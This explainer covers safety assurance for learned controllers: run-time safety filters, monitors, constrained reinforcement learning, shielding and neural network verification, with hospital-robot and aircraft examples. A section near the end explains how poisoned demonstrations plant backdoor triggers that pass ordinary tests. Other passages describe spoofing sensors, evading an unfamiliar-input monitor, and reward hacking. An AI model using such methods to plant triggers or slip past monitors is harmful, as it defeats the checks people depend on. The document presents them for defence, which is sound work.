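| The true distance is 0.5 m shorter. | 0.375 m | Slow down at 0.75 m/s² or more |
| A wet floor halves the braking. | −0.25 m | Brake fully, though it will stop too close |
| The obstacle is a patient approaching at 1 m/s. | −0.625 m | Brake fully, though it will touch the patient |

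In the last row, h also includes the 1.5 metres that the patient covers while the robot brakes.

If the sensor always reads half a metre too much, the filter guarantees only d ≥ −0.5 metres instead of d ≥ 0. The error uses up the entire margin, so the robot may stop only when it touches the patient. With a switch that starts to brake at the last moment, the robot would still be moving at 1 metre per second when it came within half a metre of the patient.

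If the makers know the largest possible error, they can subtract it from every reading. This restores the guarantee, but when the reading is accurate, the robot stays a full metre away instead of half a metre. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more general method, which adds a bounded disturbance w to the model of the machine and requires the barrier constraint to hold for every possible value of w. If those values form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, the filter only has to check the corners. For the illustrative robot, the worst corner would combine the weakest brakes, the fastest patient and the largest sensor error. The real checker also has to allow for the brake delay, which adds another 0.3 metres to the stopping distance at full speed.

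An attacker doesn't have to respect these bounds. Someone who forges a laser reading can make a patient appear four metres further away as easily as half a metre. Comparing the laser with other sensors helps only if the attacker cannot falsify all their readings in the same way. False readings can also keep a robot from moving by showing an obstacle that isn't there.

The checker must also respond safely when it detects that its own inputs are unreliable. The F-16's ground-collision system does not act if a supporting component has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might lead it to roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. Not acting is reasonable when a trained pilot is flying. On the hospital robot, a checker that switched itself off would leave the learned policy unsupervised, so a controlled stop is usually better.

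### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been on F-16 fighter jets since the autumn of 2014. The pilot is the primary controller. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When that path would touch the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

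In May 2016 a student pilot fainted over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the system took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues list the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Not interfering ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins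 less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

The rescue is good evidence that a simple backup can save a machine when its primary controller fails, but it is weaker evidence for robots that work among people. The jet carries a map of the mountains, which don't move, whereas the hospital robot has to detect each patient. Pilots also seldom fly at the ground, so the jet's backup rarely has to intervene, while a poorly trained policy might need correction every few minutes.

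### A neural network on the taxiway

Collins Aerospace applied the method to a neural network in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the safety architecture, which follows ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for keeping the behaviour of complex functions in uncrewed aircraft within safe bounds.

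Three monitors estimate the same distance by other means. The preferred one uses satellite navigation. A second finds the centre line with conventional image processing, takes over if the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, and can reset the first. If neither works, a third starts from the last good estimate and adds up measured accelerations. One program selects the most trustworthy estimate, and another, the contingency manager, then orders "normal", "slow" or "halt". The team generated both programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that they are correct.

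The "slow" order is there because an aircraft that stops on a runway creates a new danger. Driving slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

To test the monitors, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the runs that Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The presentation doesn't give the number of runs, the failure rate or the number of needless stops, so it shows that the architecture can work but not how reliably.

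Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can, because satellite navigation measures what the network estimates. For the hospital robot, a laser can measure the distance to an obstacle, but no equally simple device can tell whether a cupboard holds the right medicine. Run-time assurance is strongest when a conventional sensor can measure what the safety rule is about.

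### Collision avoidance in the air

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration in which a second aircraft played the intruder for a test aircraft. When an alert came in, a neural network and a conventional planner each produced an avoidance plan. The run-time software predicted where the intruder would go and where each plan would take the test aircraft. It then assessed whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart and selected a plan.

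The demonstration covered encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell and a deliberately faulty network. In another case, the aircraft had to replan so that the software could look further ahead. Again, the presentation gives no counts of flights, interventions or failures. Engineers also checked this network by formal proof, which is a separate kind of evidence.

Like the formation flight software, this design relies on position reports from another aircraft. These reports came from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions by radio. A forged broadcast would distort the assessment of both plans, so the conventional planner would offer no protection.

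NASA published better numbers for an eight-rotor drone, although its primary controller was an ordinary commercial autopilot, not a learned policy. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, reports 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022 in which separate safety software only recorded what it would have done. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, the software's commands took effect. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the team did not damage the real motors or autopilot. A maker could test in the same order, because recording interventions without acting on them reveals false alarms before they can cause trouble.

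### Filters for vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter to a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. A separate vision-language model identifies the obstacle that matters most for the task. An object detector finds it in the image, depth cameras locate it in space, and software encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter keeps that ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper. The filter's calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step.

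When the gripper could move and rotate, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9% over 1,600 simulated episodes. When it could move but not rotate, the share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Collisions remained because these assumptions sometimes failed and because the filter protected only the gripper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) are newer and cover more of the arm.

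The filter also raised the share of completed tasks in these simulations from 57.8% to 67.5% with full movement, partly because the arm no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it needed. But on the longest tasks, the share fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Steering around an obstacle can bring the arm to places it never visited in training, where the policy may behave erratically.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback on a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. They tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with 20 attempts in each condition. Every attempt without the filter led to a collision, and none did with it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the arm completed the task.

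| Condition | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, ordinary demonstrations | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Filter, ordinary demonstrations | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, demonstrations along varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, demonstrations of avoiding obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Every row used the same number of demonstrations. In the third row, people guided the arm along curved or offset paths with nothing in the way, so nobody had to predict which obstacles it would meet. From these demonstrations, the policy learned how to continue after the filter pushed the arm aside.

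The policy trained on varied paths still needed the filter. When Huang and colleagues removed it from the π0.5 policies in the sponge task, the one trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of attempts with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The policy trained to avoid obstacles did worse, at 65% and 35%.

The table shows no collisions in 240 attempts across the filtered conditions. If the attempts were independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. This result is promising for a gripper near a basket but not enough for a robot that passes hundreds of patients a day.

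A filter that only brakes along the planned path, like the illustrative robot's, avoids most of the problem of unfamiliar places because it keeps the robot on a route the policy was trained on. However, the robot will wait behind a parked trolley until somebody moves it. Makers who want the robot to drive around the trolley need to include such detours in the training data or use the filter during training as well.

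### Robots that cannot simply stop

Every backup controller needs a state in which the machine can safely remain. A small fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can circle in a clear area. A spacecraft can coast in an orbit that avoids its neighbour. Cutting the power to a humanoid robot in mid-stride makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

The simplest model of balance treats a walking robot as an inverted pendulum. To come to rest, it must put its foot down ahead of its centre of mass by the distance

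v√(z/g),

where v is its speed, z the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration of gravity. At 1 metre per second and a height of 0.9 metres, that is about 30 centimetres. The safe set therefore depends on whether the leg can reach that spot in time, and on whether the floor there is dry and empty. If a patient's foot is already there, the robot has no safe stop. Engineers have applied both switching and barrier filters to two-legged walking, but the backup has to be a complete, tested movement and not a power cut.

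Even a wheeled robot sometimes needs more than one backup. The example robot should stop for patients, but it must not remain in a fire doorway. The software on NASA's drone ranked three backups, with landing immediately first, flying to an assigned landing place second and hovering third. Another monitor checked whether the autopilot could carry out the chosen action. Hovering, for example, requires working navigation, so the monitor would block it after a navigation failure but would always allow an immediate landing.

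Jäger and colleagues give a path-following wheeled robot several backup controllers. For each one, they calculate in advance the positions and headings from which it can safely return the robot to the path. While the robot is driving, the software combines these results for the current conditions, and it can switch backups during a recovery. Having more backups to choose from enlarges the region in which the learned controller may drive without being overruled.

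The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real robot with a controller that had learned by imitation. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case. The illustrative hospital robot reserves 2 milliseconds per cycle for its checker, so the average would fit easily but the worst case would not. Makers have to reserve enough time for the worst case, because the checker might be slowest just when a patient steps out.

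Backups can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If each danger has its own recovery, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary in doing so. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes longer to build and more work to verify. The hospital robot's makers could rank its rules in advance, placing stopping for a person above clearing the doorway, and test every pair of rules that could apply together.

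### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The checks described so far detect danger from where the robot is and what it is about to do. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is meant to give an earlier warning by measuring how much the current sensor data differ from the training data. On the taxiway, it would help when a network trained only on morning images has to work in afternoon light.

A simple version stores a summary of the network's internal representations of the training images, then calculates how far each new image lies from that summary. Cofer lists a more elaborate method, called Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection. Before deployment, it finds which changes to the network's weights would hardly affect its answers on the training data. During operation, it estimates how much those changes would alter the answer for a new image. If they would alter it a lot, the training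 data did not determine the answer. NASA researchers have also worked on monitors for a network of this kind, as He and Schumann describe in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*.

Either method produces a score, and engineers must choose the score at which the robot reacts. Suppose the illustrative robot examines ten images a second and its monitor raises a false alarm on one familiar image in a thousand. The monitor would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds, or about 288 times in an eight-hour shift. If the robot stopped each time, the nurses would soon ask for the monitor to be turned off, as the F-16 pilots would have done. Requiring several alarms in a row before the robot reacts reduces the number of false stops but delays the reaction.

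The score also measures how unfamiliar a scene is, which is an imperfect guide to danger. New curtains may produce a high score even though the policy drives past them safely. A glass door may produce a low score because it looks much like the corridors in the training data, yet the policy treats it as open space. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can look for a pattern that misleads the policy while keeping the score low.

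These weaknesses matter less if the monitor only adjusts how cautiously the robot behaves. On the taxiway, Cofer used the monitor to help decide when the aircraft could resume normal driving after a "slow" or "halt" order. The hospital robot could slow to 0.5 metres per second when its images look unfamiliar. This would cut its stopping distance, including the brake delay, from 1.425 metres to 0.225 metres. The laser-based filter would still be responsible for keeping the robot away from patients.

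## Training the policy under safety constraints

If the policy keeps proposing unsafe movements, the filter can overrule them, but the example hospital robot will repeatedly brake and wait. The makers therefore want a policy that seldom needs correcting. Imitation alone doesn't ensure this because the loss it minimises has no term for safety, but the makers can add one with reinforcement learning.

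### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy practises a task, usually in simulation, while a program scores each step with a number called the reward, r. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's weights so that movements become more likely if they led to higher totals than usual. Over millions of steps, it tries to maximise

J_R = E [ Σ_t γ^t r_t ],

where E is the average over many runs and the discount γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

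The reward may not capture what the designers wanted. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes reward hacking, in which a robot maximises its reward in an unintended way and often fails at its job. It also gives the example of an agent that appears to have learned to reach a goal square but has actually learned to reach green squares.

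The obvious way to add safety is to subtract a fixed penalty for each contact with a person, but the right penalty is hard to find. Suppose the illustrative robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for a contact. A shortcut through a crowded waiting room that allows one more delivery and causes five contacts then earns 5 points more than the safe route. If the penalty is 1,000 points per contact instead, the policy may learn to stand still.

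### Limiting the expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and the harm apart. At each step, a cost c_t is 1 if the robot breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. With J_C = E [ Σ_t γ^t c_t ] as the expected cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

In practice, the training procedure maximises J_R − λJ_C and keeps adjusting the multiplier λ:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)).

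λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit d, which penalizes violations more heavily, and falls while the policy is within the limit, which gives the task more weight. The number α sets how fast λ changes.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to vision-language-action models. They first trained a policy for the task alone, and by the end of training it still committed about 11.6 violations per run while searching for objects. They set d to a fifth of that, 2.32. With their settings, λ = 0.001 and α = 0.035, a policy that still averages 11.6 violations changes the multiplier to

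λ_new = 0.001 + 0.035 × (11.6 − 2.32) ≈ 0.326.

The weight on violations, λ/(1 + λ), therefore rises from 0.1% to about 25% in one step. If the average then dropped to 2 violations, λ would fall slightly, to 0.315.

The constraint limits only an average. If a hospital accepts 0.1 contacts per run, a policy that causes one contact in every tenth run meets the limit, and so does a policy that causes ten contacts in every hundredth run, perhaps all with the same patient. Discounting also makes later contacts count less. With γ = 0.99, the value in SafeVLA, a contact at step 200 counts for 13% of a contact at the start. SafeVLA also gives every violation the same cost, whether the robot bumps into a wall or knocks a knife off a table.

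The limit also doesn't hold under new conditions. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in the search task, the average rose from 1.9 violations per run to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the training limit. Hu and colleagues, who developed a filter that needs no retraining, object that methods like SafeVLA need a lot of computation and treat safety as a soft goal. The second objection applies to the illustrative robot because its first requirement allows no violations. Constrained training can reduce how often the robot's filter has to act, but it can't replace the filter.

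### SafeVLA's results

Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated mobile robot with an arm to find objects in multi-room homes, pick them up, or do both. They counted five types of violation: getting stuck or colliding in corners, hitting things that had gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, making precariously placed objects fall, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. All three policies in the table started from the same imitation-trained model. Each cell gives the share of completed tasks and the average number of violations per run.

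| Task | Trained for the task only | Trained with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

The published 83.58% reduction in violations compares SafeVLA with the task-only policy. It is based on the total across the three tasks, so it mostly reflects the fetch task. Task success rose by about 3 percentage points on average, probably partly because the safer robots got stuck in corners less often.

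SafeVLA was also safer when it failed. When unfamiliar goals and instructions made nearly every run fail, it averaged 2.2 violations, compared with 71.7 for the task-only policy, and it often stopped moving after a short search. A hospital robot that stops when it can't complete a task is much safer than one that keeps ramming a door, though it may still block the corridor.

The evidence from real hardware is limited. Zhang and colleagues ran the pick-up task on a two-armed robot and published videos, but they don't report the number of trials. Separate software converted the camera images into object positions before the policy received them, so the test provides little evidence of how well the policy handles real images.

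### Safer training in 2026

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, judge a run by its worst moment instead of its total cost. They train a second network to estimate a safety value,

V(s) = max_π min_t γ^t ℓ(s_t),

where ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed. If V(s) is negative, the robot will eventually break the rule whatever policy it follows from there. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the safe set, which here the network has to estimate from images.

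Where the estimated safety value is high enough, training uses only the task reward. Elsewhere, it pushes the policy towards movements with a higher safety value instead. SORL, an earlier method that Li and colleagues discuss alongside SafeVLA, also used a learned estimate of future failure to guide training. To get margins for many thousands of images, Tayal and Nambi have a general vision-language model rate features such as the distance to an obstacle and the room to manoeuvre. They then calibrate these ratings with one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened.

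Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA in five simulated environments and counted a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a single violation. By that measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of the fetch runs, below the 63.7% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for completing the task, and ShieldVLA succeeded in 49%. Across the five environments, ShieldVLA's success rate was on average 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's, but it ranged from only 32% to 68%. Tayal and Nambi report an average cut in safety cost of 57% in their abstract, but the reductions in their five environments average about 47%.

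A variant that learned only from whether the robot had collided was safer in some tests. On a simulated wheeled robot, its safety cost was 2.8 per run instead of 6.9, but it succeeded in 31% of runs instead of 54%. A maker who puts safety first might prefer it. ShieldVLA runs without a shield after training. Tayal and Nambi had not yet tried it on a physical robot.

*SafeDojo* (2026) provides the best evidence from real robots. Its policy trains inside a learned video model, which predicts the images that would follow a proposed movement. One network scores the predicted images for progress on the task, and another estimates the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle. The training procedure compares 16 possible runs from the same starting point and uses a multiplier, like SafeVLA's, to balance progress against contact. The video model was trained on 1,500 simulated runs for each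 group of four tasks, half of them with collisions, so the collision data didn't require crashing a real arm.

The researchers then placed a box in the path of real Franka arms and tested each method ten times on each of five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster. They added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task for the real robots. The table gives results for four of the seven methods.

| Training | Completed, of 50 trials | Completed without touching the box |
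|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 | 5 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| Practice in a video model without a safety cost (WoVR) | 33 | 11 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

WoVR completed almost as many tasks as SafeDojo but touched the box in two thirds of the completed trials. Measuring only task success would have hidden this difference. SafeDojo's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but if the trials were independent, its true rate of safe success could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

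In simulation, SafeDojo had a safe success rate of 53.3%, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA, when obstacles were placed as in training. With obstacles in new places, the two methods were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. The selected policy's average predicted cost was 0.10, below the limit of 0.2, but the simulated arm still touched an obstacle in about 27% of runs across the familiar layouts. *SafeDojo* warns that meeting the limit in training doesn't establish that the robot will meet it in deployment. The method is also sensitive to its starting settings. In one test, raising the initial multiplier from 0.2 to 0.6 cut safe success from 58% to 26%.

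### Blocking unsafe actions during training

SafeVLA and its successors learn about collisions by colliding with things, which is acceptable only in simulation. The alternative is a shield, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as run-time assurance applied during training.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shielding in a small simulated world with lava. Before training starts, software calculates the risk of every action in every state. The agent may then choose only actions whose risk is below a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and committed few violations. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training. A robot with a camera has far too many states for this calculation, so its makers would use a filter instead.

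If a shield always stops the robot in time, the policy may never learn to brake safely by itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, examined this by training 880 agents with and without shields. The agents balanced a pendulum or docked a spacecraft, which had to slow to less than 0.2 metres per second within 20 metres of its target. For each set-up, they trained ten agents from different random starting points and tested each one 100 times, with the shield on and with it off.

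The table shows success rates for one learning algorithm and a shield that switches to a backup controller. Some agents also lost reward whenever the shield intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Shield on in the test | Shield off in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
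| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the shield, and that whether they do is partly down to the random starting point. Penalising agents when the shield intervened made dependence less likely. Agents that trained without a shield and lost reward for violations were consistently among the best when tested without one. Agents learned better with switching shields than with filters that make small corrections, probably because a switching shield waits until the last moment to intervene and lets the agent explore more.

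These small networks were given their exact position, so the percentages do not transfer to a hospital robot. The same test can still be applied to one by running its policy in simulation with the filter off and comparing the results. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate other studies of safe reinforcement learning, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the comparisons were fair. This is a good reason to seek independent replications of the SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo results, which all come from the methods' developers.

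A policy's dependence on its safety filter matters less if the filter stays on in deployment. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that it must, because the safety guarantee covers the corrected actions and not the policy that proposes them. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid needless interventions. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through its filter and leaves safety out of the task reward.

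*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) presents a proof that training behind a safety filter need not lower a policy's final performance. The proof concerns the end of a very long training process, and a real filter that blocks harmless movements will still make the robot slower.

The illustrative robot's makers could train with the filter on and penalise the policy whenever the filter intervenes. They should still measure how the policy behaves in simulation with the filter off, because a filter that assumes dry floors will brake too late on wet ones. If the policy has learned to slow down early, the robot may still stop in time, but if it relies on the filter, a single wrong braking assumption makes both protections fail.

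### Adversarial training and varied simulation

Neither a cost limit nor a shield prepares the policy for someone who alters its inputs. In adversarial training, a program searches for changes that make the policy fail and then trains the policy to act correctly despite them. For changes to camera images, the aim is to

minimise over θ: E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ; o + δ) ],

where L is the training loss, o the image, δ a change to it and ε the largest change allowed. The inner search looks for the worst change, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce the resulting loss.

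This makes training take much more computing. If the search takes ten steps per image, each update needs about eleven times the usual amount. In image recognition, networks trained this way are also usually less accurate on unaltered images. A hospital robot might similarly stop for harmless shadows, so its makers should run the old and new policies on the same ordinary deliveries and compare their times and needless stops. The training protects only against the changes covered by the search, so training against faint noise across the whole image doesn't prepare a policy for a large poster.

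A related approach is to search for unsafe behaviour in a trained policy and then retrain it on those cases. Hamilton and colleagues note that most such studies start from a policy that already performs well, and that starting with an untrained one takes longer.

Randomised simulation can vary the lighting, floor friction, load, sensor delay and furniture between runs, without searching for the worst conditions. SafeVLA drew on 150,000 generated indoor scenes. When Zhang and colleagues instead used simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, violations in the search task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per run and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Variety therefore improved both safety and performance. However, the test homes were also varied, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety in training would make a robot worse at working in one unchanging corridor.

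Training for the worst conditions can slow the robot considerably if the policy cannot tell which conditions it is in. Suppose the makers of the illustrative robot simulate floors on which the brakes slow it by anything from 0.5 to 1 metre per second every second. On a dry floor, it can stop from 1.5 metres per second within 1.43 metres. To stop within the same distance on the worst floor, it must drive no faster than 1.1 metres per second. A policy that cannot recognise a wet floor must drive that slowly everywhere, about a quarter below the robot's top speed. If the policy can sense how quickly the robot slowed at the last corner, it can reduce speed only on the floors where that is necessary.

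### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

A robot's attack surface includes its training data and the models its developers build on. SafeDojo started from OpenVLA-OFT, a published robot policy, and built its simulator on Wan 2.2, a published video model. ShieldVLA took its safety scores from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. Anyone who can alter a model that produces safety scores can influence what the robot learns to treat as dangerous, without changing any demonstrations.

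An attacker who can add demonstrations can plant a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. The attacker adds a few demonstrations that pair the trigger with a wrong movement, and the policy learns this association alongside the behaviour in the normal demonstrations. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the policy passes them. Liu and colleagues describe triggers that are words, physical objects, patterns in the robot's state or sequences of movements.

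Watching a sample of the recordings is a weak defence. If 50 of 100,000 demonstrations are poisoned, someone who watches 1,000 chosen at random has only about a 39% chance of seeing even one, and may not recognise it. The makers of the illustrative robot could take several further precautions:

- They record who made each demonstration, with which robot and when, and sign the files at the point of recording, although a dishonest contributor can still sign bad data.
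- They keep a list of every base model, dataset and scoring model, with a digital fingerprint of each file, and refuse files that don't match.
- They train a second policy without one contributor's data and compare the two. A large difference in a few unusual scenes is a reason to examine that contributor's recordings.
- They test the policy with objects, signs and phrases that have no bearing on the task and look for sudden changes in its movements.

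No list of test cues can be complete, so passing these tests doesn't prove that a policy has no backdoor. If a backdoor is triggered, the command checker can still stop the robot from driving into a patient. The dispatch software needs its own check that the robot is at the right address before it unlocks the compartment, in case a trigger sends medicines to the wrong ward.

### Simulation, supervised practice or learning in service

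The early stages of training are only realistic in simulation. SafeVLA needed 15 million steps for its simpler tasks. At one step per second, a real robot would have to drive continuously for 174 days, with many collisions near the beginning. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that simulation is only as good as its model of the world, while physical testing is limited by the situations it covers and the time available.

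Supervised practice on a real robot can correct the simulator's errors. Ellis and colleagues describe one form in which the robot works by itself, a person takes over when it goes wrong, and the policy learns from the correction. If the supervisor takes one second to react, the illustrative robot travels 1.5 metres at top speed but only 30 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second. It should therefore practise slowly, with its filter on and with staff playing the patients.

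Learning after deployment would let the robot adapt to new furniture and routines, but it would also let anyone in the corridor influence the policy. If visitors always jump aside, the robot may learn that it doesn't need to slow down for people, which would endanger patients who can't move out of the way. Every change to the weights also produces a policy that nobody has tested. The makers can get much of the benefit by having the robots record difficult situations while their weights stay fixed. They can then remove suspicious recordings, retrain the policy in simulation and submit it for approval as a new version.

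## Checking the trained policy by proof and by searching for failures

Before the makers of the example hospital robot submit a new policy for approval, they need to know where it still fails. They can prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a stated range, but today's methods only work for fairly small networks and simple rules. They can also search a simulator for conditions in which the robot breaks a rule. This works for a policy of any size, but it can't show that no failures remain.

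### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Most artificial neurons add up their weighted inputs and pass the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a toy network uses two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, to compute a braking command:

y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The reading x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The rule is that y must be at least 0.8. A tester could try a million pairs of readings and still miss a bad one between them. A verifier calculates with whole ranges instead:

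1. The first sum, 2x₁ − x₂, lies between 1.2 and 1.8.
2. The second sum, x₁ − x₂, lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. Both sums are always positive, so ReLU changes neither.
4. The output y therefore lies between 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5.

These bounds are correct, but they don't settle whether y can fall below 0.8. The value 0.5 would require x₁ to be 0.9 in the first sum and 1.1 in the second, which is impossible. A better verifier keeps the formulas as well as the ranges, so it can simplify (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) to x₁. This shows that y lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the rule holds.

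The calculation gets harder when a sum can be either positive or negative. If x₂ can be as high as 1.2, there are two cases to check. When x₁ is at least x₂, y still equals x₁. When x₁ is smaller, the second ReLU gives zero and y = 2x₁ − x₂, which falls to 0.6 at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1.2. This pair of readings breaks the rule, so it is a counterexample. A network with 30 such undecided neurons could have more than a billion cases, so verifiers first tighten the bounds and then split into cases only where necessary.

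### A collision-avoidance network that did not turn away

Boeing's network for avoiding other aircraft, which flew with run-time assurance in the demonstration described earlier, is small enough for this kind of check. It has eight inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and two layers of 64 neurons. It outputs a turn rate of up to three degrees per second in either direction. It learned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft.

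Engineers examined it with Marabou, a verifier that searches for inputs satisfying a set of linear constraints. They placed the two aircraft exactly 2,000 metres apart at equal speed v and asked whether the network could choose a turn that brought them closer. The distance d changes at the rate

ḋ = v(cos α − cos φ),

where α is the angle between the intruder's course and the line from Boeing's aircraft to the intruder, and φ is the corresponding angle for Boeing's aircraft after its turn. Marabou can't handle cosines, but for angles between 0 and 180 degrees the distance shrinks whenever φ is smaller than α, and Marabou can check that comparison.

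The engineers left out situations in which no permitted turn could have kept the aircraft apart, but they still found violations for every intruder direction they sampled. In one case Cofer shows, the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

The network behaved as expected in only one of the six typical encounters checked, which included a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind. When both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns its aircraft away. In a separate test, shifting the scaled inputs by no more than 0.02 changed the command from a strong left turn to a right turn, which could make the aircraft swing back and forth.

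The likely cause is that training rarely brought the aircraft to the edge of the permitted distance. Engineers can add the exact situations in the counterexamples to the training, which a few test flights would be unlikely to reveal.

However, each of these checks covers a single decision. The network might correct a bad turn a second later, and a series of reasonable turns might still end in a collision. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) describes a more complete check on five of the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The verification tools analyzed the networks, the switching between them and the aircraft's motion together. They guaranteed safety in every scenario the researchers proposed, even with uncertainty about the aircraft's starting position.

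### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the problems that verifiers faced in this year's annual contest. The table shows four of them.

| Network | Size | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Ten rules about the turning advice |
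| Vision transformer | 2 or 3 layers | The answer stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255. |
| Indoor object recogniser | 4 or 6 layers | The answer stays the same if the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million weights | The answer stays the same if between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly. |

A verifier can't necessarily prove much about a network in the contest. A better guide to what verifiers can prove is a set of six image classifiers that researchers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. The researchers gave α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the contest, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about these classifiers. It left 5% of the questions undecided overall, and 14% for one classifier.

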